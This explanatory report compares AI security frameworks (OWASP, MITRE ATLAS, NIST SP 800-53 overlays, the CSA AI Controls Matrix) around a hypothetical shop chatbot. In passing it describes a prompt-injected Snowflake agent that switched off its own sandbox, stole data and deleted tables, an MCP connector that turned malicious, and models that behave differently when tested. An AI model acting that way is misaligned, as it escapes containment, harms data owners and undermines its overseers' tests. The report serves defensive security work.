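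OWASP's ranking helps a team with two weeks left before launch decide where to start, which ATLAS doesn't do because MITRE deliberately doesn't rank its techniques. But OWASP's order is for LLM applications in general and may not suit a particular one. The furniture shop doesn't train models, so Data and Model Poisoning, in fifth place, probably matters less to it than Improper Output Handling, in tenth, especially if its website displays the chatbot's replies without checking them for malicious code.

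### AISVS and its testable requirements

OWASP has a separate document for checking systems, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which it calls a "catalogue of testable security requirements". It is a control catalogue like SP 800-53 but much narrower, and it leaves governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which run from training data to monitoring.

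One requirement reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can ask for the schedule and check the logs to see whether the credentials changed. A companion wiki lists the threats each requirement addresses, concrete audit steps, the evidence to collect and any known gaps. ATLAS mitigations don't include this kind of detail.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that face customers or handle personal data, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The furniture shop should therefore aim for Level 2, as OWASP recommends for most systems in production.

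Citations of AISVS requirements should give the version, because the chapters and requirement numbers have changed. A draft from spring 2026 had 14 chapters, including one on privacy and one on human oversight. Neither subject has its own chapter in version 1.0, although Beard notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the chapter on agents still requires human approval for high-impact actions. In the draft's inventory of controls, OWASP's *付録 D* (Appendix D), requirement 9.4.3 concerned audit logs that reveal tampering. In version 1.0 it concerns rotating credentials. OWASP therefore recommends writing the number as v1.0-C9.4.3.

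### Prompt injection in all three documents

The table follows the furniture shop's poisoned email through the Top 10, ATLAS and AISVS.

| | OWASP Top 10 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | AISVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | LLM01, Prompt Injection | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Requirements on input validation and tool responses |
| Content | A weakness, with scenarios and advice | An attacker's method, with links to tactics, cases and mitigations | Conditions that a tester can check |
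| Use for the shop | Learning that customers' emails are dangerous and what to do first | Working out what the thief might do before and after the email | Checking whether the chatbot's software screens incoming text |
| Main limitation | No sequence of attack and no evidence to collect | No standard for an adequate defence | No required success rate for the screening |

In the spring draft, requirement 2.1.1 requires developers to treat all external input as untrusted and screen it with detection rules or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and suspicious. Under requirement 2.1.2, system and developer instructions override the user's when they conflict. Requirement 10.4.1 covers text that reaches a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. If the shop's chatbot reads its inbox through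 an MCP connector, the thief's email arrives as a tool response. Beard reports that version 1.0 requires developers to screen such responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model.

A recent flaw in Snowflake's Cortex Agent shows why the extra detail matters. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the agent had a human approval system of the kind the Top 10 recommends. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a code repository's README file that made the agent run a command the approval system failed to recognise. The agent then set a flag that let it work outside its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and used stored credentials to steal data and delete database tables. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. The agent would have appeared to meet a checklist requirement for human approval. The AISVS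 draft also required application logic, never the model, to enforce access control, and a tester who checked that requirement might well have noticed that the agent could switch off its own sandbox.

The same post criticises AISVS for not explaining how to measure success. A screening filter could pass while catching only a small share of attacks, and ATLAS's guardrails have the same problem. A fixed pass rate would be hard to set because it would depend on which attacks the tester tried, but OWASP could at least require organisations to state a target and test against it.

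Another problem is that companies often rent a model from a large developer and cannot inspect its training data or weights. The post estimates that such companies control perhaps 10% of what AISVS describes. The furniture shop could check its own input filters and tool permissions, but for much of the rest it could only ask its supplier for evidence.

The post's most worrying objection is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The draft dealt with this only at Level 3, although it could undermine results at every level. It matters less for requirements that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as who can open which database, which is a good reason to test those first.

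*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between checking an agent's design and controlling the agent while it runs. A company might verify that its invoice-checking agent has suitable permissions, but its software must still decide whether to allow each database query or call to another agent. The paper proposes a system for making those decisions. OWASP (2026) is also extending its guidance towards enforcement while agents are running, and announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation for this purpose.

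### How well the lists match

OWASP publishes crosswalks, tables that link the entries of one framework to those of another. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. The 2026 Top 10 also has its own appendix, which links to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each. Specifying versions is sensible because ATLAS changes monthly.

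A link between two entries shows only that they are related. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its prompt injection entry, *CCC.GenAI.TH01*, to both OWASP's LLM01:2025 and ATLAS's AML.T0051. The table's column for the strength of each link is zero for both, presumably because nobody has rated them yet.

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, tested the match with cases. They took 52 ATLAS case studies and compared them with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications using directed content analysis, a method in which researchers start from existing categories and sort material into them. They presented the work at AMCIS, an information systems conference. The abstract reports "substantial but uneven alignment" but gives no figures. It names three kinds of gap:

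- OWASP categories that ATLAS cases rarely illustrate
- vulnerabilities specific to one modality, meaning a type of data such as text or images
- attackers' preparations, which OWASP's categories do not capture

ATLAS's own cases suggest where such gaps come from. The man who wore a wig to fool an identity check exploited a face-comparison system, which falls outside a list about language models. The researchers who copied ProofPoint's email filter to practise on did most of their work before sending anything, and a list of application weaknesses leaves out that stage. Some OWASP categories may have few cases because a company has little reason to report an expensive month of computing to MITRE as an attack.

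The sample also limits the result because most ATLAS cases are exercises, so a category could have few cases only because it interests researchers less. A good match between a case and a category does not show that following OWASP's advice would have stopped the attack.

### Comparisons by people with their own frameworks

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) rates the main frameworks on seven dimensions. It also introduces Cisco's own framework, which has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques.

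| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-agent systems and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple types of data | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

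Cisco's framework is the only one with "Yes" in every row, which is unsurprising because Cisco chose the rows and they closely follow its own design principles. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists are presented as covering harmful content in general. But the "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools was already too harsh when the report came out, because MITRE had added its first agent-focused techniques three months earlier. OWASP's "No" for multiple types of data is also out of date, because the 2026 prompt injection entry covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

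In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) present a taxonomy of 38 Model Context Protocol threats. They searched the protocol's specification for things an attacker could control and compared the results with existing frameworks. They kept only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use, which makes the list more credible than a list of purely hypothetical threats.

Shen and colleagues' example of a poor fit is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after a user has checked and accepted it. They found that it falls under several categories of OWASP's agentic list but matches none exactly. ATLAS includes a real case, a false Postmark connector that turned malicious in a later version. It could go under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, because the connector came from outside, or under Identity and Privilege Abuse, because it misused the agent's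 authority to send mail.

Their complaint is partly that the categories are too broad, which a list of ten can't avoid. If OWASP gave every mechanism its own entry, the list would be as long as ATLAS. An attack that fits two categories isn't a problem for a developer who reads both, but it makes counts of attacks by category unreliable.

Shen and colleagues used ATT&CK instead of ATLAS in their main comparison. They reasonably object that a poisoned tool description would have to be classed under ATT&CK's "Supply Chain Compromise", although the mechanism is different. But MITRE had added the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" to ATLAS the month before their paper appeared, and it fits the Postmark case much better.

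Shen and colleagues are most convincing on remedies. They group threats by the kind of defence required, and for a rug pull they recommend technical checks on a tool's identity and contents, such as signatures on its description. A developer who sees only the label "supply chain" might check the connector once, at installation, when it was still harmless. To stop the Postmark attack, the developer would have had to keep the agent on the checked version and review each update before the agent could use it.

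## NIST's security controls and their adaptation to AI

Keeping an agent on a checked version of a connector and reviewing each update before installing it are ordinary configuration management practices. Government agencies followed them long before AI agents existed, and SP 800-53 has a family of controls for them. NIST's recent work on AI security is based on the view that most measures that protect an AI system also protect other software, so it makes sense to adapt the existing catalogue before writing a new one.

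### Families, controls and enhancements

Revision 5 of SP 800-53, the current edition (NIST, 2020), has 20 control families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and AU for audit. The latest release listed on NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* is 5.2.0, from 27 August 2025, which deals mostly with installing software updates safely. American federal agencies must use the catalogue for their information systems, except for national security systems, which have their own rules. Others can use it voluntarily.

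NIST explains the format using AU-4, which covers log storage. The *base control* is to set aside enough space for audit records. A *control enhancement*, AU-4(1), is to also move the records to a different system at intervals the organisation chooses. Enhancements make a base control stronger or more specific, and an organisation that selects one must implement the base control too. Each entry also has a discussion section, which gives advice, and a list of related controls.

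The order of the entries says nothing about their importance. Access control comes first because it begins with A. NIST also never reuses the number of a withdrawn control, so nobody will confuse AC-13 in an old audit report with something newer. (Anyone who has had to renumber their AISVS requirements may envy this.)

### Baselines and tailoring

An organisation needs only some of the controls. It first judges whether a failure of the system would do low, moderate or high harm. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives a starting set of controls, called a *baseline*, for each level. The organisation then *tailors* the baseline by adding or removing controls and filling in the blanks NIST left in the wording.

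AC-7, the control on failed logins, has several blanks for the organization to fill in. The furniture shop might allow five wrong passwords in fifteen minutes, then choose from a list of responses, such as locking the account, delaying the next attempt or telling an administrator. These choices become part of the control, and an assessor judges the shop against them. A shop that allowed 500 attempts could meet its own limit, so a good assessor also asks why the shop chose that limit.

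NIST calls a control that several systems share a *common* control. The shop's door locks and staff training, for example, protect the chatbot as well as the till. A new AI system can therefore inherit a good deal of protection on its first day.

### Reading AC-6 as an assessor

AC-6, least privilege, allows only the access needed for assigned tasks. Its wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, has no blanks for the organization to fill in, so an assessor must first find out what the tasks are.

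NIST defines a control as effective if it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. SP 800-53A, the companion volume on assessment, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing. The table applies them to the shop.

| Method | For a clerk | For the chatbot that sends email |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | The clerk's job description and list of permissions | The permissions of the chatbot's account, the tools it can use and the addresses it can write to |
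| Interview | The manager who approves access | The developer who connected the chatbot, and whoever decided what it is for |
| Test | Log in as the clerk and try to open the payroll | Use the chatbot's account to open the record of a customer who has not written, then to email an outside address |

The interview may be the hardest part, because the chatbot probably has no written description of its task. The developer can justify almost any access if the task is "helping customers", but answering delivery questions from the person who wrote requires only that person's record and permission to reply to that address. By this narrower standard, the shop fails both parts of the test.

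The assessor should run the test with the chatbot's account, without going through the model. If the database denies access to another customer's record, no wording in an email can change that. If the assessor only asks the chatbot for the record and it declines, an attacker may still get the record with a better-worded request.

Control enhancements add more detail. AC-6(2), which The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE* reproduces, requires people with access to security functions to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. An agent that both resets staff passwords and reads newsletters should likewise have two accounts. AC-6(10) forbids ordinary users from carrying out privileged functions, and its discussion mentions bypassing protection against malicious code. This seems to cover the Snowflake agent that switched off its own sandbox, but the discussion defines non-privileged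 users as "individuals", so an assessor who reads it literally might not apply the control to the agent, though a sensible one would.

AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so a shop that rated its system low would have to add it. General-purpose assistants are harder to assess than the shop's chatbot because the access they need changes as they work. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST has asked industry whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time. That could limit agents to the access they need, but whatever adjusts the permissions would become a good target for attackers.

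### The overlay project

An *overlay* is a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system or setting. It can change the controls' wording, fill in blanks and add guidance, so that organisations don't each have to work out, for example, what "baseline configuration" means for a machine-learning model.

On 14 August 2025, NIST announced a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a project with five proposed use cases: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers of AI (NIST, 2025). As an example of an agent, ExecutiveGov describes a workplace assistant that creates calendar entries. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the main reason for reusing SP 800-53 is that AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, and many organisations already have the controls and the procedures for assessing them.

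In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST takes attacks from its 2025 taxonomy, finds SP 800-53 controls that address them, works out which of those controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the controls to a use case. The two use cases are a model that predicts when machines will need repair and one that scores job applicants' CVs and learns from later interviews and hires.

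NIST planned five reports: an overview (IR 8605), then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. It aimed to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. By May, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) gave the timing as "2026 - early 2027". On 20 October the project became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". At the start of December, the newest item listed on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline.

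Sixteen months after the concept paper, NIST had renamed the overlays but had not published a full draft of any of them. The volume on agents, which the furniture shop needs most, is due to come last.

### Three controls from the January outline

Of the outline's 11 worked examples, five are already in the moderate baseline and six would be additions. The outline cites attacks only by number, so the names below come from the 2025 taxonomy.

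| Control | What it asks of any system | What the outline adds for predictive AI | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Only the access that assigned tasks need | Separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor the model, each limited to particular data, model files and computers | Model poisoning and data poisoning (NISTAML.011, .013) |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Scans for weaknesses, as often as the organisation decides | Scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, with attention to machine-learning libraries | Targeted poisoning and model poisoning (.024, .026) |
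| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Stopping information from leaving the system | Tests for what outsiders can learn through normal use of the model | Privacy attacks, including model extraction and membership inference (.03, .031 to .034) |

Separate identities make poisoning harder. If the program that monitors the CV model could also change its training data, an attacker who took over the monitor could train the model to prefer certain applicants. But the model also learns from applications, and least privilege doesn't stop someone from submitting fifty invented CVs, because anyone is allowed to apply.

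RA-05 is the only worked example in which NIST fills in a blank. Tying scans to changes in the model is sensible, because a team may retrain a model far more often than it replaces a server. The control fits the cited attacks less well, because a scanner looks for known software flaws and a poisoned model can run on software that has none. At best, the scan finds a vulnerable library that an attacker could have used to reach the model.

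NIST extends SC-07(10), its control on preventing exfiltration, further than any other existing control. Preventing exfiltration usually means detecting a large file leaving the network, but a model can leak secrets through its ordinary answers. In *model extraction*, an attacker rebuilds a model from its replies. In *membership inference*, an attacker works out whether a certain person's data was in the training set, which for the CV model could reveal who had applied for a job. The outline suggests checking whether an attacker could plant data that makes the model reveal more. An assessor who normally examines firewalls would need new skills for that check, or help from a colleague who has them.

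All 11 examples have a new discussion section, but none has a new requirement. An assessor judges an organisation against the completed control statement, and the discussion is advice to use as needed. Apart from the scan times in RA-05, a company could therefore ignore everything NIST added for AI and still meet the literal wording of the controls. NIST's format allows changes to the requirement itself, so a later draft could fix this.

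The links to attacks also look unfinished. The discussion of system monitoring, SI-04(02), mentions poisoning and *evasion* (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), but the entry cites only model extraction. The entry on denial of service, SC-05(03), cites no attack on availability. It too cites model extraction, perhaps because extraction and denial of service can both involve floods of queries. These links are supposed to be the reason for choosing each control, so the gaps matter even in an outline.

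### The draft Cyber AI Profile

In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a broader document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596). According to its abstract, the profile follows the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general guide to managing security risk. The profile is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework, which researchers have audited against known attacks.

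An outcome describes a result without specifying how to achieve it. PR.AA-01, for instance, is the outcome that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. The draft considers each outcome under three headings: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). Under Secure, the draft notes for PR.AA-01 that AI systems may need their own identities so that organisations can trace the systems' actions. The references for PR.AA-01 include 14 SP 800-53 controls, two ATLAS mitigations and several OWASP documents.

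A manager can use the outcome to ask whether anyone is looking after the chatbot's credentials, but an assessor needs the controls to decide what to check. The Profile is therefore a good starting point for talking to a budget holder, and its references lead to the detail. It isn't binding, but Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark.

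NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, many about its ranking of each outcome as high, moderate or "foundational" priority. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session on 28 April, NIST preferred to drop the ranking. It argued that priorities differ between hospitals and shops, that they would go out of date, and that a low rank could stop a security team from getting money for something it urgently needs. These are fair points, but without the ranking, a small company with no security expert would lose the only part of the Profile that showed what to do first.

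Others objected that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" could hide real differences between AI and other systems, such as attacks through prompts. The draft used the phrase wherever NIST had found nothing specific to AI. For example, NIST considered encrypting model weights no different from encrypting other stored data. NIST's preferred replacement, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", drops the vague word "standard". But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still treats an organisation's existing security programme as sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk, so the commenters' main objection still stands.

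For agents, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for 5 May proposed additions to selected outcomes, such as treating all external content as untrusted, checking before the agent uses a sensitive tool, setting transaction limits, and being able to disable an agent's identity quickly. These are only examples for discussion, but the furniture shop could act on them now, and they are more useful to it than anything the overlay project has released so far. In November 2026, the page for the Profile, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

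### What reusing the catalogue gains

The case for NIST's approach is mostly practical. An agency that already assesses its systems against SP 800-53 has trained staff, procedures and evidence that it can extend to a chatbot. With a separate AI standard, it might first need a year to learn the vocabulary.

Many attacks on AI systems also depend on ordinary security weaknesses, such as the open registration at Clearview AI and the exposed servers in the ShadowRay case. Access control and configuration management address both. An older mapping, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, links least privilege to techniques such as stealing passwords from a computer's operating system, which an attacker can do without fooling a chatbot.

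Some controls in the catalogue also suit machine learning well. The outline's list of 48 further candidates includes SI-19(06), *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. It is a recognised defence against membership inference.

### What it leaves out

Those 48 candidates are listed in catalogue order, with least privilege for engineers a few lines below voltage controls for power equipment. A team that can afford only five gets no help in choosing. MITRE's SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI affects, which narrows the choice but still leaves a long list. Teams have to rank the controls themselves, and a record of actual attacks is probably the best basis for that.

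NIST can work quickly. It finalised Release 5.2.0 about five weeks after publishing the draft, and NIST (2025) quoted its own Victoria Pillitteri on the aim to "develop and issue standards at the pace of technology". But that release added only one control and two enhancements. The overlays cover a much less settled subject, and NIST also has to read the responses it receives, including more than 500 on agent security that will inform the agent overlay. Agents are changing in the meantime, and an industry coalition warned in Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that rarely updated frameworks would struggle to keep pace. The Center for Internet Security, which runs a smaller catalogue called the CIS Controls, issued guides for language models, agents and MCP connections in April 2026, as Zawya's *CIS, Astrix,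 and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* reports. Two security vendors helped write them, which may explain both the speed and some of the emphasis.

The hardest problem is that some attacks on AI have no close counterpart in the catalogue. AC-7 limits failed logins, but the thief who emails a complaint about a wobbly table never logs in and can send as many emails as he likes. SI-10 has software check that input is in the right form, and his complaint is a valid email. For SI-03(08), which concerns unauthorised commands, NIST's outline suggests screening input for commands much as defenders screen for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can keep SQL commands and data apart because SQL has a fixed grammar, but English has no such grammar, and a language model reads its instructions and the customer's email as one stream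 of text. The comparison works better for the predictive systems that the outline covers than for a chatbot. NIST seems aware of the difficulty, since it asked reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

Incident response has a similar gap. Security teams usually look for someone who has got in without permission, but a chatbot that emails customer records to a thief is using its own valid account. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST now plans to revise its incident-response guide, SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other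 unintended actions.

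## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance published a complete control catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, in July 2025, five weeks before NIST announced its overlay project. It extends the Alliance's existing catalogue for cloud computing, the Cloud Controls Matrix, much as NIST plans to extend SP 800-53. The AI Controls Matrix is free to download and has already had its first major revision.

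### What version 1.1 contains

Version 1.1 came out in June 2026. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, it has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first version. Most entries state a duty and leave the method to the organisation, which may be why the Alliance calls them objectives. Seventeen domains come from the cloud catalogue and deal with subjects such as encryption, staff, data centres and logging. The eighteenth, Model Security, has 13 controls. (Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* calls this domain new in version 1.1, but it was in the first version too.)

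The spreadsheet comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions, links to other frameworks, and guidelines for implementing and auditing each control. A machine-readable edition, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), followed in August.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles, and the Alliance wrote separate guidelines for each. A cloud service provider runs the computers, and a model provider trains the model. An orchestrated service provider offers a platform that connects models to other systems, an application provider builds the product, and an AI customer uses it. A furniture shop that bought its chatbot ready-made is an AI customer. If the shop's own developer connected a rented model to the inbox, the shop is also an application provider and has more controls to carry out.

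Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the wording of the controls. The 13 Model Security controls cover the training process, scans of model files, checks that a file is genuine, monitoring, failures, openly published models and safe file formats. Three of them are about documentation. Bregkou lists prompt injection among the threats that the domain addresses, but none of the controls mentions it. The controls that the shop needs against its poisoned email are in another domain, Application and Interface Security. AIS-09 requires an organisation to filter input for adversarial patterns, according to its own policies. The whole of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." This leaves much open to dispute between the shop and its assessor, so they would depend heavily on the guidelines.

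### One row, read across the columns

The spreadsheet sorts every control by type, ownership, architecture, lifecycle stage and threat category. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists the possible values for each. One control, MDS-08 (Model Integrity Checks), requires an organisation to compute checksums for its model checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and compare them at least once a year, or after the model changes hands. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever the file changes.

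| Column | Possible values | MDS-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific; AI and cloud-related; cloud-specific | AI-specific, since other software has no model checkpoints |
| Ownership | The five roles, alone or shared | The model provider creates the checksums; model, orchestrated service and application providers compare them |
| Architecture | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data | Storage, where the model files are |
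| Lifecycle stage | Preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery, retirement | Mostly development, deployment and delivery, when files change or move |
| Threat category | Nine categories | Insecure supply chain, and arguably model manipulation |

The ownership entry follows the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the control's wording.

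The ownership column is probably the most useful, because it records who is responsible for each control. Critics of OWASP's AISVS complained that companies that rent a model can't check most of what it covers. The matrix has the same problem. A company that rents a model over the internet never holds the model file, so it can't compute a checksum, but it can at least use the ownership column to find out whom to ask.

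The auditing guidelines list seven checks for MDS-08, including whether the provider uses a strong algorithm, who can access the stored checksums, and whether every released version has a checksum. These checks are much more useful to an auditor than the short advice in an ATLAS mitigation.

The control is limited because a checksum shows only whether a model has changed since an earlier copy. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the first checksum is taken from a poisoned model and every later check will pass. If the provider checks only once a year, a swapped file could stay in use for eleven months. MDS-09 helps with swapped files by requiring a check of the model's cryptographic signature whenever the model changes hands or a system loads it from storage.

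### The nine threat categories

The last column comes closest to an attacker taxonomy. ReversingLabs, a software security company, briefly defines each category. The table sorts some known cases and a few invented ones by those definitions.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | Someone uses prompt injection or similar methods to get misleading results | The Copilot email with false bank details |
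| Data poisoning | Bad training data, planted or accidental, teaches the model wrong patterns | Fifty invented CVs sent to a hiring model |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Private information leaks | The shop's chatbot emails customer records to a thief |
| Model theft | Someone takes or replicates a model | The researchers' copy of ProofPoint's email filter |
| Model or service failure | Bugs, broken hardware or false answers | A coding assistant reports a flaw that doesn't exist |
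| Insecure supply chain | Outside models, data, software or hardware have flaws | The false Postmark connector |
| Insecure apps or plugins | Software connected to the model has weaknesses | The Snowflake agent that could leave its sandbox |
| Denial of service | The service becomes unavailable | The outsider who crashed MathGPT |
| Loss of governance or compliance | The organisation breaks laws or its own policies | A shop that can't say who approved its chatbot's access |

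The threat category column works well as a filter, so an organization mainly worried about customer data can start with the controls marked for sensitive data disclosure. The column also covers risks that don't involve an attacker, such as a broken server or a false answer. Because the nine categories are broad, they will go out of date slowly.

A security team can't tell from the column where in an attack each control would act, or whether it has three controls for one step and none for the next. In the Copilot email attack, for example, nearly all of the seven steps that ATLAS lists fall under model manipulation in the matrix. The attacker poisoned a database, but ReversingLabs defines data poisoning as tampering with training data, and the database wasn't training data. The early research has no category. A control that screens incoming mail and a control that logs the chatbot's answers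 could both have the same label, although the first works before the harm and the second mostly helps afterwards.

The column also contains no evidence of whether attackers have used each threat. Model theft and insecure supply chain look equally serious in the spreadsheet, but researchers made the ProofPoint copy, while the Postmark connector sent real people's email to an attacker. A team that can afford only a few controls would have to look elsewhere for this evidence.

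For comparison, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has linked 57 controls in the parent Cloud Controls Matrix, version 4.1, to ATT&CK techniques. Of the 792 links, 249 are for identity and access management, the largest share. Each link gives the technique's number and a comment on why the control should help. For example, the control on application programming interfaces (APIs) should help against attackers who use a cloud service's own API to run commands. A defender can look up the technique in ATT&CK to read how the attack works.

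These links also have weaknesses. The comment for IAM-16, on authorisation, is the same for techniques as different as destroying data and clearing a mailbox. The mapping uses ATT&CK 17.1, although version 20 is now out. It also omits Model Security, because the parent catalogue has no such domain. Someone would have to create a similar mapping to ATLAS to cover the part of the matrix that is specific to AI.

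The Alliance doesn't treat its categories as a substitute for an attacker taxonomy. MDS-06 requires organisations to assess the attacks that threaten each model, and the implementation guidelines refer model providers to ATLAS for attackers' methods and to NIST's taxonomy for types of attack. Auditors then check that the provider has ranked the attacks by feasibility, impact and likelihood and has tested the most important ones. MDS-07 requires the provider to harden the model against the attacks it found. The matrix therefore has a place for an attacker taxonomy, but in only one of its 247 controls. Bregkou's four steps for using the matrix are to scope, select, implement and assess, and an organisation selects controls by its role and its systems. A company could follow all four steps and not come across ATLAS until it reached MDS-06.

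### What the gap tables measure

Companies often have to satisfy several frameworks at once, and Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* recommends the matrix partly because it connects them. For each of its own objectives, the Alliance judged how far another framework covers the same ground. "No gap" means that the other framework covers the objective, "partial gap" that it covers some of it, and "full gap" that it has no real equivalent. Bregkou gives these results for version 1.1:

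| Framework compared | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | The Alliance's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI in the cloud | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (Q2 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework with AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

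The last row measures only how much of the matrix NIST covers, so full coverage of just 7% of the objectives isn't necessarily a bad result for NIST. Suppose the furniture shop has a security policy of ten rules, all of which appear in the matrix. The policy covers about 4% of the matrix's objectives, while the matrix covers 100% of the policy's rules. Neither figure shows whether the ten rules were the right ones for the shop.

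NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deliberately leaves matters such as data centres and encryption keys to other documents, including SP 800-53. Many of the 110 full gaps are therefore in areas that NIST never meant the framework to cover, as Bregkou acknowledges. An organisation that already uses both NIST documents has fewer gaps than the table suggests.

The tables also don't show what the matrix lacks. Finding those gaps would require starting from each requirement in, say, the EU AI Act and looking for it in the matrix. In July 2025, Catteddu promised that such "reverse mappings" would come "in the near future", but Bregkou's list of the version 1.1 package does not include them. Until they exist, a company can't conclude from implementing the matrix that it meets the Act.

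The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the matrix and also scored how far other standards overlap with it. Bregkou presents the matrix as an easy addition to what a company already has where the overlap is large, and as a way to fill the gaps where it is small, so either result suits the publisher. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the ratings involve a lot of judgement. AIUC-1 has a full gap on 42% of the matrix's objectives and is still rated "High", the same as ISO/IEC 42001, which has a full gap on 2%. Bregkou's reason is that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern general security, which it leaves to other standards.

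That reason is partly fair. Without those 97 objectives, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of 150, or 47%. NIST would still fully cover only 18 of 137, or 13%, even if we excluded all 110 of its full gaps.

Bregkou calls the remaining seven full gaps for AIUC-1 "genuine AI-specific additions". One of them, SEF-04, requires an organisation to exercise its incident response plans at planned intervals or after significant changes, but its wording is not specific to AI. The auditing guidelines do suggest exercises on prompt injection, so the scorer may have counted the guidance as part of the control.

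### How much of the matrix SP 800-53 covers

The Alliance's table does not include SP 800-53, the catalogue that American agencies already use. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how fully SP 800-53 covers each of the 243 objectives in that earlier version. The estimates are percentages based on "expert coverage weightings", and they average 74.4%.

The site sorts its scores into bands, with 37 objectives rated as fully covered (85 to 100%), 161 as substantially covered (65 to 84%), 43 as partly covered (40 to 64%) and 2 as weakly covered. The average would be 63% if every score were at the bottom of its band and 83% if every score were at the top. Two experts could therefore agree on the band for all 243 objectives and still publish averages about 20 points apart.

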